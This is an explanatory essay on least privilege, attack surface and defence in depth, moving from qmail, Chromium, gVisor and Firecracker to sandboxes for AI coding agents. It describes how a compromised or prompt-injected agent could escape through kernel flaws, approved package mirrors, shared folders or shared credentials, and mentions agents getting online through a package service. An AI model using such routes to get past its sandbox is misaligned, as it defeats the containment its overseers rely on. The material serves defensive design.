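Daniel Bernstein came to doubt least privilege after writing a program that used it. In the 1990s, he developed the mail server qmail as a safer alternative to Sendmail, which had a new security hole every few months. He split qmail into several processes that run under different accounts. In 1997, he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it, and ten years later nobody had claimed the money. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) attributes this record to qmail's small number of bugs and says that minimising privilege "didn't help at all".

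Bernstein objects that lower privilege may reduce the damage from some security holes but "almost never fixes the holes". In one example, researchers confined the part of the Netscape browser that looked up internet addresses so that it couldn't read the disk. A bug in that part still let an attacker take over the user's web connections, so someone still had to fix it. Bernstein makes the same criticism of qmail. An attacker who took over the process that sends mail could steal or alter all outgoing messages, though not take over the rest of the system.

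Bernstein instead recommends working towards fewer bugs, less code and less trusted code. He still supports sandboxes strict enough that no bug inside them can violate the user's security requirements. For example, his "extreme sandbox" for a picture converter lets the program read one JPEG file, write one bitmap and use a limited amount of memory. An attacker who takes over the converter with a malicious picture can choose what the bitmap looks like, but could have done that anyway by sending a different picture.

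The main reply is that reducing damage is worthwhile in itself. *Qmail retrospective* (2025) agrees that the bug still needs fixing, but contrasts an attacker who crashes an online shop with one who steals its customers' names, addresses and card details. *Browser Security*, by Reis, Barth and Pizano, treats the severity of vulnerabilities as one of three separate factors in the danger to browser users, and sandboxing as the way to reduce that severity. This reply is strongest for zero-days, because a limit already in place can contain a flaw before defenders know they need to fix it.

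The success of qmail is also weaker support for Bernstein's view than it appeared in 2007. Bortzmeyer (2010) objected in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité* that Bernstein compared qmail only with Sendmail and ignored newer rivals such as Postfix, which also divides its work among separate processes. The security firm Qualys then reported in *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) that it had exploited a qmail flaw, public for 15 years, to run commands as almost any user except the superuser. Bernstein replied that he recommends running every qmail service with a memory limit, which protects against this flaw. His defence was therefore a restriction from outside the program. But the case also supports his point about damage, since protecting the superuser account is little help to users whose mail an attacker can read.

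The evidence supports Bernstein's standard for a good sandbox but not his rejection of least privilege. OpenSSH comes close to that standard. Before login, each unprivileged process serves only one connection, so an attacker who takes one over gains little beyond control of their own session. Chromium's 2008 design did not meet the standard, because an attacker could use one site's page to steal another site's data, a problem Bernstein had pointed out in browsers the year before. Site isolation brought Chromium closer by separating data by the site it came from. But even without site isolation, the 2008 design was useful because it could keep many attackers away from the user's files.

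Bernstein is right that some code has to be almost free of bugs, because restricting the renderer doesn't protect against a flaw in the browser process. Splitting a program makes this more achievable by reducing the amount of privileged code to check. The original proof of seL4 took about 12 person-years, and according to *microkernels really do improve security*, the effort grows with the square of the code size. Proving all of Linux correct is therefore infeasible. Google now combines both approaches in Chrome by keeping the sandbox and using Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, to rewrite components that have had many bugs.

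### How far the results apply to agents

OpenSSH's monitor can be strict because logging in always involves the same few steps. The developers could make a short list of every operation that needed privilege. A coding agent's tasks vary too much for such an exact list, but agents with a narrow job are easier to restrict. Google's agents for finding bugs in Chrome examine source code without running it, on machines without general internet access. They can't open files outside the source code directories, and each program on those machines can contact only approved destinations.

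The percentages from OpenSSH and Chromium don't apply directly to agents. Chromium's 70% counts flaws that would let an outsider start running code inside the sandbox, but a coding agent already runs code there without needing a flaw. The relevant flaws for agents are in the software around the sandbox, like the 11 in the browser process or the operating system flaws that attackers used in 2025. The designs are still relevant because both teams assumed the attacker fully controlled the restricted part.

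Permissions in Chromium can also change with the task. Its developers couldn't know in advance which files a user would want to upload, so the browser process displays the window for choosing a file. The user's choice gives the requesting renderer permission to upload that file until the renderer closes. A compromised renderer can't make the choice itself. An agent could get access to a document in the same way, when the user attaches it to a request. This works less well if the agent has to work out which files it needs, as a coding agent often does.

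Separating data by source is harder. Bernstein argued that an operating system's protection becomes "meaningless" once a single program handles data from several sources. An agent that summarises an inbox puts messages from many senders into one model, and any message could contain a prompt injection. Chrome can separate websites because most of them work independently, but people often use an agent to combine material from different places. Bernstein suggested that mail programs process each message separately and merge the results as late as possible. An agent system could summarise each message in its own sandbox, but the model that combined the summaries would still read text that every sender had influenced.

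## How does giving an agent less software to reach lower the chance of a break-in?

Splitting OpenSSH into two processes left its flaws in place but made most of them less useful to an attacker. Another approach is to keep attackers from reaching the flawed code. Suppose a malicious package takes over the coding agent's installer, and the host's kernel has a zero-day. The attacker can use the zero-day only if the sandbox lets programs call the part of the kernel that contains it, so a sandbox that blocks that part stops the attacker from using the flaw, even if the defenders don't know it exists.

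### Attack surface and reach

Shrinking the attack surface, which is the code and interfaces an attacker can try to exploit, lowers the chance of a break-in. If an attacker does take over a component, the damage is lower when the attacker's reach, meaning the data and systems they can then affect, is smaller.

A sandbox can reduce the software a program can reach without limiting the data it can access, though people often treat these as one benefit. For example, gVisor, an open-source sandbox developed by Google, reduces how much of the host's kernel a program can use. According to its documentation, users should not confuse it with tools that "limit the scope of access for a service". If the owner puts a customer list inside the sandbox, an attacker who takes over a program there can still read it.

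The table shows what five controls would do for the coding agent. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file.

| Control | Chance of a break-in | Damage after one |
|---|---|---|
| Block system calls that the agent's tools don't need | Lower, because less of the kernel is open to attack | The same, because a kernel exploit still gives control of the host |
| Remove support for package formats the project doesn't use from the mirror | Lower, because less of the mirror's code handles requests | The same |
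| Limit the token to one repository | About the same | Lower |
| Keep other projects' files off the host | The same | Lower |
| Block all connections except to the mirror and the code-hosting site | Lower, because the attacker can't directly try flaws in other company systems | Lower, because stolen files can't go straight to the attacker's server |

For any single flaw, a smaller attack surface either stops the exploit or makes no difference. A system-call filter, for example, stops an exploit of a flaw in a call it blocks but doesn't help if the flaw is in a call it permits. Limits on what a compromised agent can access don't depend on guessing where the flaw is, but they help only after a break-in.

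### Measuring an attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs or vulnerability reports. Manadhata and Wing later developed this idea into a formula. It covers three kinds of resource that an attacker can use: methods, which are functions that exchange data with the outside; channels, such as network connections; and data items, such as files that both the program and outsiders can use. Each resource gets a score equal to its damage potential, *d*, divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it, *e*. The attack surface is a set of three totals:

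(sum of *d/e* for all methods, sum of *d/e* for all channels, sum of *d/e* for all data items)

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, a channel's on its protocol, and a data item's on the type of data. The attacker's effort depends on the access rights they must have first.

For example, suppose the coding agent's mirror has a search function that runs with administrator privileges and needs no login. On an invented scale, its damage potential is 5 and the effort is 1, so it adds 5 to the total for methods. Requiring an administrator login might raise the effort to 5, which would lower the score to 1. Running the function under a restricted account instead might lower the damage potential to 1, which would also give a score of 1. The login keeps most attackers out, while the restricted account reduces what they gain. Because the measure combines the chance of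 a break-in with the damage, a lower score doesn't show which one has improved.

A lower score also doesn't mean there are fewer exploitable flaws. A mirror with two functions, one of them badly flawed, is easier to break into than a mirror with twenty sound functions. The measure is most useful for comparing two setups of the same software, where turning off a function also removes its flaws.

### What each type of sandbox shares with the host

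The host's kernel gives each ordinary container its own view of files, processes and the network, but programs in every container call that same kernel directly. As *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it, "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them". To get out, an attacker needs one exploitable flaw in the kernel code that the container can reach, or in the software that sets up the container.

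**System-call filters.** A filter makes the kernel refuse some of a program's requests. The program still talks to the host's kernel, so it remains "only one system call away from host compromise", according to gVisor. How much a filter can block depends on what the program has to do. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A picture converter could run under a very tight filter, but the coding agent may run compilers, test suites and whatever else a project uses, so its filter has to be much looser.

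gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and carries out system calls itself. For instance, when a program requests its process number, the Sentry returns it from its own list without contacting the host. The Sentry needs the host for some things, such as waiting and reading files, but a filter restricts which calls it can make. A helper process called the Gofer manages access to files. According to the gVisor project, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

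The guest is the operating system inside a virtual machine. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the disk, network card and other devices for the guest. On Linux, the monitor usually works with KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. An attacker who controls the guest must exploit the monitor or KVM to reach the host. Amazon Web Services built Firecracker, a monitor for small virtual machines called "microVMs", to run its cloud customers' code. AI sandbox services such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use Firecracker, according to *SideKernel* (2026).

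Firecracker's developers kept KVM but removed as much as they could from the monitor, leaving it without sound, video, USB or graphics devices. AWS describes a keyboard with a single button, used only to reset the machine. According to Firecracker's documentation, a program called the jailer also restricts the monitor in production, so an attacker who takes over the monitor has another barrier to pass.

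**Full virtual machines** work the same way but imitate many more devices. When Agache and colleagues compared QEMU, a widely used monitor, with Firecracker, QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker had about 50,000. Both also relied on KVM's 120,000 lines. QEMU can run many more kinds of operating system, but it gives an attacker inside the guest more device code to attack.

| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What an attacker must exploit to leave |
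|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel | The kernel or the container software |
| Container with a system-call filter | The same kernel, with fewer calls available | A permitted part of the kernel, or the filter |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, which only gVisor's own processes call | The Sentry, and then usually the host's kernel |
| Small virtual machine | KVM and a small monitor | The monitor or KVM, and then any restrictions on the monitor |
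| Full virtual machine | KVM and a large monitor | The same, with more device code to attack |

Specialists disagree about where gVisor belongs in this order. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) considers it weaker than a virtual machine because it relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtual machines rely on the host too, and that code imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call. Both designs expose much less of the host than an ordinary container does, so which is safer depends on how well their developers wrote and configured the code that remains exposed.

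The comparison is also less clear on a Mac. *SideKernel*, which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents, leaves open whether microVMs are more secure than Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. Programs in Seatbelt share the host's kernel, but the kernel enforces a policy on what each one may do.

### Measurements of five agent sandboxes

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products on one Linux server with their default settings. In one test, they ran a short Python data-analysis script 100 times and recorded which kinds of system call reached the host. They also checked how many kinds each product's filter would allow, and counted published vulnerabilities over the two years to May 2026. In the table, an "escape" is a flaw that could let an attacker affect the host from inside the sandbox, even if nobody has published a complete exploit.

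| Product and underlying software | Kinds of host call used | Kinds of host call allowed | Published flaws | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 8 | Filtered, number unknown | 2 | 1 |
| E2B (Firecracker microVM) | 13 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 25 | No filter | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 41 | 84 | 3 | 0 |
| Daytona (runc container) | 62 | No filter | 4 | 4 |

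The sandbox types differed, as expected, in how many host calls they used. Linux had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same two years, far more than all five sandboxes combined. A container is exposed to every one of those vulnerabilities that an ordinary program can reach. With a microVM, an attacker who exploits the same flaw in the guest's kernel gains control of the guest but not the host.

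Daytona isn't very representative of containers in general, though, because it runs them in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual system-call filter. That filter is fairly loose anyway. It blocked 44 of more than 300 system calls in a 2017 count, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed in May 2026 that this was still true.

Products of the same type also differed a lot. The researchers checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that earlier exploits had used. gVisor exposed five and E2B seven, but Arrakis exposed 12, one more than Daytona, partly because it let ordinary programs use an interface for running further virtual machines, which few agents need. Many of the features in a microVM belong to the guest's kernel, so this result doesn't mean Arrakis is weaker than a container overall, but it does show that a product can add attack surface that its type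 of sandbox doesn't require. By default, Arrakis and microsandbox also ran code with full administrator privileges inside the guest, so an attacker there could control the virtual machine without exploiting the guest's kernel.

The counts of published flaws are weaker evidence of safety. libkrun's count of zero may mean only that few people have looked, since the project has no fuzzer, a tool that automatically tests software with large numbers of unusual inputs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking for this reason. They also point out that a small attack surface limits how much code an attacker can reach, but not how many bugs that code has.

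Firecracker, for example, had one of the smallest attack surfaces in the study, and by the researchers' count it had no published escape before 2026. Two followed that year. One was a memory error in code for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. Agache and colleagues had listed PCI in 2020 among the features Firecracker left out, so the flaw was in a later addition. The other was a flaw in the jailer, the program meant to contain an attacker who had taken over the monitor, and it could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

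gVisor had no escapes in those two years. Its only earlier one, from 2018, came from a gap in the filter around the Sentry. Getting past gVisor therefore doesn't always take a flaw in the host's kernel.

Outdated software is another weakness. The developers of the underlying software usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but products built on that software were slower to include it. At the time of the test, Arrakis still used a version of Cloud Hypervisor adopted in February 2025, more than 15 months earlier. An attacker may not need a zero-day against such a product, because a known flaw could be enough.

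### Do commonly used parts of the kernel have fewer flaws?

If some kernel code is safer than the rest, a sandbox could allow only that code. Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Lock-in-Pop* that everyday use is a good indicator of which code is safer, because flaws in code that many programs run should be found sooner. Flaws in rarely used code can survive for years.

To identify the commonly used code, two students worked with programs from the 50 most popular packages in Debian, a version of Linux, for 20 hours in total. They also used the test machine as their ordinary desktop for a week. A tool recorded every line of kernel code that ran. The researchers then took 40 severe kernel vulnerabilities from the US national database and found the lines developers had changed to fix each one.

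Only one of the 40 flaws was in the commonly used code, which made up 12.4% of the kernel. An even spread would have put about five there. Li and colleagues estimate, with 95% confidence, that the flaw rate in this code was between 0.2% and 53% of the rate elsewhere, a wide range because it is based on a single flaw. Two older rules of thumb were less useful for predicting where flaws would be in the same data. Device drivers, which an earlier study had found especially buggy, made up 8.9% of the code and had four of the 40 flaws, about as many as an even spread would give. Old code wasn't noticeably safer than new code either.

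The team then built a sandbox, Lind, that uses only commonly used kernel code. Lind carries out programs' complicated operations in its own restricted environment, using 33 simple functions. For example, it asks the kernel to open files only with common options. The researchers compared Lind with two container systems, Docker and LXC, and with Graphene, which recreates parts of Linux for each program, using 35 kernel flaws that they could trigger from an ordinary program. In each sandbox, they ran either code known to trigger a flaw or a fuzzer that tried every system call a million times, and recorded whether the flawed lines ran.

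| Sandbox | Flaws reached, out of 35 | Kernel lines reached | Lines outside commonly used code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXC | 12 | 127,300 | 56,400 |
| Docker | 8 | 119,000 | 49,500 |
| Graphene | 8 | 95,500 | 33,300 |
| Lind | 1 | 70,300 | 0 |

Lind reached 59% as much kernel code as Docker, but it reached only one flaw while Docker reached eight. Graphene also reached eight flaws, despite reaching less code than Docker. Which code a sandbox reached therefore mattered more than how much, which is another reason not to rely on the size of an attack surface alone. Lind's one flaw was in a basic memory function that it couldn't avoid using, and the other three sandboxes reached it too.

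These results probably overstate the danger in every sandbox, because running a flawed line of code isn't the same as exploiting it. The test also works less well for flaws that depend on precise timing or on several parts of the kernel interacting. The Docker figure is out of date, because Li and colleagues describe Docker as passing on system calls without filtering them by default, which is no longer true. Two students' habits are also a narrow sample of how people use Linux, and a coding agent might run unusual build tools that need the less common options.

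Li and colleagues didn't test full virtual machines or microVMs, but Agache and colleagues cite their study in support of Firecracker because, in their experience, a virtual machine monitor mostly uses common kernel code. That is plausible, since a monitor does the same few jobs whatever runs inside the guest. In the 2026 tests, Firecracker used the same set of host calls for the data-analysis script as for a trivial task. But nobody in either study counted the flaws that a microVM could reach.

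### What proofs and memory-safe languages can rule out

Besides removing code, developers can reduce the number of reachable flaws by improving the code that remains. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, sometimes allowing an attacker to run their own code. Programmers have to avoid these errors themselves in C, but languages such as Rust and Go prevent most of them automatically. According to AWS, Firecracker's developers chose Rust partly because it prevents buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry in Go.

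This protection depends on the language's tools working correctly and on programmers leaving the checks on. Both languages let programmers bypass the checks in code marked "unsafe", which low-level software sometimes needs. gVisor's developers say they keep such code in separate, clearly named files so that reviewers can find it. Memory errors still occur in sandbox software written in safe languages. Firecracker's PCI flaw was one. Cloud Hypervisor, also written in Rust, had another in its virtual disk code in 2026. Its developers warned that an attacker could use the flaw to escape to the host.

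A memory-safe language also can't detect when a program handles memory safely but does the wrong thing. The flaw in Firecracker's jailer was about which files it would write to, and Rust's safety checks don't cover which files the owner meant to protect.

Formal verification can rule out many mistakes in logic as well as memory errors. The proof that seL4's code matches its specification does both, but it assumes that the hardware works as the developers modelled it, and Spectre showed that this assumption can fail. The specification also has to forbid everything the owner wants to prevent. Someone still has to set up the permissions, and if an engineer mistakenly writes a rule that gives the coding agent access to the customer database, a verified kernel will enforce that rule.

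Neither method covers software outside the code it was applied to. Even if the coding agent ran on a verified kernel, its mirror could have a zero-day.

### Useful connections add attack surface

An agent that can't contact anything is hard to attack from outside and can reach little to attack itself, but it also can't do much work. Each connection it needs makes more software reachable. gVisor's developers note that an attacker doesn't have to break out of a container if the container can contact an exploitable service on the host, and they conclude that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

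The coding agent's mirror has to interpret package names, look up versions, download files and store them. It may also have a search page, an upload function and support for a dozen package formats. An attacker in the sandbox can send requests to any of this code that the network filter and the mirror's login rules don't block. Putting the agent in a microVM instead of a container doesn't stop those requests, because they travel over a connection the company has approved. OpenAI's agents got online through a package service in July 2026.

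Sharing a folder between the host and the sandbox also gives the agent more software to reach. Code on the host must handle the sandbox's requests, and other programs on the host may open files that the agent has changed. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that shared files can also leak information between sandboxes. Giving the agent a copy of the files and checking its changes before accepting them can narrow this connection. *Tracekit Box*, a microVM system for agents, accepts or rejects each file separately when the agent tries to write it back.

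Keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and the proxy in *Tracekit Box* also removes credentials from the replies that the agent receives. But to do this, a proxy has to interpret traffic that the attacker controls while holding the credentials it is meant to protect, so its code is new attack surface. This is usually a good trade-off if the proxy is small and does one job, but less so if it supports many protocols and gains new features every month.

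A short network allowlist, the list of addresses an agent may contact, can also expose more software than its length suggests. Three addresses might be three simple download servers or three large services with hundreds of functions, any of which an attacker could misuse, as in the Cowork uploads. The filter that enforces the list can also have flaws. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported one in a commercial sandbox that could let data leave through an approved server.

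A company can keep a connection and still reduce its attack surface. It can turn off the mirror's upload function, remove unused package formats and allow the agent to request downloads only. It can also reduce the mirror's reach by loading it with a fixed set of packages and disconnecting it from the internet. The mirror's code would be as exploitable as before, but taking it over would no longer give an attacker internet access. This setup is less convenient because someone has to add each new package to the mirror before the agent can use it.

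## How much protection does a second barrier add?

Defence in depth means using several barriers so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. For example, to steal another project's files from the host, an attacker inside the coding agent's sandbox has to escape the sandbox and then get the files past the network filter. Suppose each barrier fails against one attack in ten. The protection the filter adds depends on how often both barriers fail against the same attack. The probabilities and losses in the worked examples below are illustrative.

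### Independent and shared failures

If the two barriers fail independently, a sandbox failure doesn't change the chance that the filter fails. The filter still stops nine in ten of the attacks that get past the sandbox, so the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Now suppose that a fifth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in an operating system that both use. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.02 and defeats both barriers. Each barrier also fails from separate causes with probability 0.08, so both fail that way with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. The total probability that both barriers fail is about 0.026, so the second barrier cuts the risk by a factor of about four instead of ten.

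Further barriers with the same weakness add very little. A third would lower the combined failure probability only to about 0.0205, nearly all of it due to the shared weakness, whereas three independent barriers would give 0.001. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even a comparatively small common cause can dominate the combined failure probability.

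Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten AI safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability that all ten fail is still 0.1, and nine of the techniques add nothing. If a fifth of each technique's failures were common to all ten, the probability would be about 0.02, which is proportionally much closer to the perfectly correlated case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence, and most of the benefit depends on that independence.

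The general formula follows from the definition of covariance, a measure of how far two things vary together. Let A equal 1 if the first barrier fails and 0 if it holds, and let B do the same for the second. The product A × B is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability that both fail. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which gives:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

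If two barriers fail independently, the covariance of their failures is zero. In the example with a shared cause, it is about 0.016. When each barrier fails with probability 0.1, the covariance ranges from −0.01, if they never fail together, to 0.09, if they always do.

It is more practical to know how often the second barrier fails once the first has failed, which is the joint probability divided by the first barrier's failure probability. In the shared-cause example, this is 0.026 ÷ 0.1 = 0.26, so the filter fails against about a quarter of the attackers who get past the sandbox. A company that tested the filter separately would measure a failure rate of 0.1 and overestimate its protection.

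The formula covers only one path to one kind of harm. Suppose the attacker can also send the files out through the package mirror, where a single barrier fails with probability 0.1. Even if the two barriers on the first path are independent, the chance that at least one path is open is 1 − (0.99 × 0.9), or about 0.11. Adding a third barrier to the first path would hardly reduce that chance.

### Why separately built barriers can still fail together

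Barriers can fail together even if they share no components. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They studied N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output.

Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ(x) is the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If you pick two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

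P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

This variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so on average, separately written programs fail together more often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

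Attackers vary in skill, much as inputs vary in difficulty. Suppose half of them are beginners who get past each barrier 2% of the time, and half are experts who do so 18% of the time. Each barrier fails 10% of the time overall, but both fail 1.64% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if failures were independent, because most attackers who pass the first barrier are experts.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee assumed what they considered a reasonable spread of difficulty, with single programs failing on 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs made failures about 100 times rarer. Had the programs failed independently, failures would have become more than 100,000 times rarer. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had little real data on difficulty, so these figures show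 only how wrong the independence assumption could be.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that use different development methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method gets its own difficulty function. The covariance between the two functions replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative.

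For example, suppose half of all attacks exploit the kernel and half misuse an approved service. One barrier fails against 18% of the kernel attacks and 2% of the service attacks, and the other does the reverse, so each fails 10% of the time overall. If their failures are independent within each type of attack, both fail 18% × 2% = 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent overall. If attackers all switched to kernel attacks, the first barrier's failure rate would rise to 18%, but the joint rate would stay at 0.36%.

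Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this reasoning to pairs of intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of an attack. They point out that the two best systems are not always the best pair. Suppose a company already has a barrier that fails with probability 0.1. If it adds a second barrier that fails with probability 0.05, but only when the first has failed, the probability that both fail is 0.05. If it instead adds a barrier that fails more often, with probability 0.1, but independently of the first, the probability that both fail is 0.01. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack, because a single average does not show which weaknesses overlap.

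Littlewood and Strigini argue, against some security specialists, that probability applies to deliberate attacks, because a system's owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come and the attacker doesn't know everything about the system. They accept that intent matters in other ways. Once attackers discover a hole, they may use it intensively until someone fixes it, so the first break-in and later ones need different models.

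### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a direct test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and could use any reference books, but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

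They then ran every program on the same million random test cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a carefully checked reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. That is about ten times the number expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently, which is about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

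About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson attribute the first mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry, and they don't blame the specification for either. Students at both universities made the same errors, so separating the programmers did not prevent these errors.

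Using several programs still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote. Voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed a "casual programming process", that there were too few acceptance tests, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, which had six teams using six programming languages, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

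Knight and Leveson replied that the count of identical faults in this comparison doesn't show how often failures coincide, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested whether failures were independent. One of the critics took part in a later NASA study of 20 programs, which did test for independence and also rejected it.

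The critics' argument is stronger on how much testing can achieve. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes another set of 20 programs, in which fewer than 12% of the 61 faults were correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. But the two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification, a shared cause that separate teams can't remove. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for their problem, and that conclusion has held up.

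AI coding agents also make the same mistakes as one another. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents from different companies in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs used the wrong circle in the same geometry calculation. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of the original average. Voting easily corrected that program's unusual errors but did much less to correct errors that many programs shared.

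Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, or 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference. Many of the models were small or already old, so the percentages may differ for current ones.

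Knight and Leveson, like Ron and colleagues, used random inputs, and Nogueira and colleagues used prepared sets of tests. But an attacker keeps searching for an input that makes a barrier fail, so the tenfold excess in the 1986 experiment is not an estimate for sandboxes. It does mean that a company can't assume its barriers fail independently just because two different teams, or two different AI agents, built them.

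### What an agent's barriers often share

Barriers that are nearly independent against one attack can fail together against another. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of several servers with different passwords. An attacker who has to guess each password does more work for every extra server, but one who exploits a flaw that all the servers share can break into the rest with almost no extra effort after the first.

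For the coding agent, five kinds of sharing are especially important:

| What the barriers share | How one failure can defeat both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A kernel flaw removes the sandbox's file limits and a network filter on the same host | Run the filter on another machine |
| Credential | One stolen password gives access to both the mirror's settings and the code-hosting site | Use a different credential for each |
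| Administrator | An attacker who takes over one engineer's account can turn off the sandbox and the filter | Require a second person to approve changes |
| Configuration | One mistaken line in a shared settings template opens both the sandbox and the filter | Keep separate settings and test each limit from inside the sandbox |
| Supporting service | An attacker who takes over the company's login service can pose as an administrator of every system that relies on it | Use a separate login for at least one barrier |

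A shared credential was one of the weaknesses in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. Shared credentials are easy to miss because the systems that use them can run on different machines and use different software, and a network diagram would show two barriers.

Using different software for each barrier is also not enough on its own. gVisor's kernel shares no code with the host's, but an engineer can still turn gVisor off by mistake. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* calls the aim functional independence, meaning that the failure of one barrier doesn't make another substantially more likely to fail when it is needed.

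A company can also introduce a shared weakness by using AI to build and check its barriers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If the models share a blind spot, one may write a network filter with a flaw that the others don't detect. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in their programming tests, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. In both cases, testing with a different model is safer than reusing the same one, though neither result suggests that this makes the checks independent.

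Testing can make barriers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. If a company checks its sandbox and its filter with the same tool, the flaws that remain in both will be the kinds the tool misses.

Nobody can measure very small joint failure rates directly. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software that has to be extremely reliable. Security teams usually have even less data, because they see few successful break-ins. A claim that two barriers fail together only once in a million attacks therefore rests mostly on the assumption that they fail independently. Listing what the barriers in each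 design share is a more reliable way to compare two designs than multiplying the barriers' estimated failure rates.

### Expected loss

The probability that both barriers fail leaves out the damage an attacker does when only the first fails. Expected loss includes it by weighting the damage from each outcome by its probability. Suppose an attacker takes over one of the coding agent's tools with probability q = 0.2 and, with no permission limits, causes damage of 100. The expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20.

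Now add a limit that reduces the damage to 5, which is the harm an attacker can do with only the access the agent needs for its job. The limit itself fails with probability r, and the damage is then 100 again. The expected loss becomes:

q × [(1 − r) × 5 + r × 100]

| Chance that the limit fails after a break-in (r) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 20 |

Even a limit that fails half the time cuts the expected loss almost in half. It reduces the loss unless it fails after every break-in. No limit of this kind can bring the loss below 1, because the agent keeps the access it needs.

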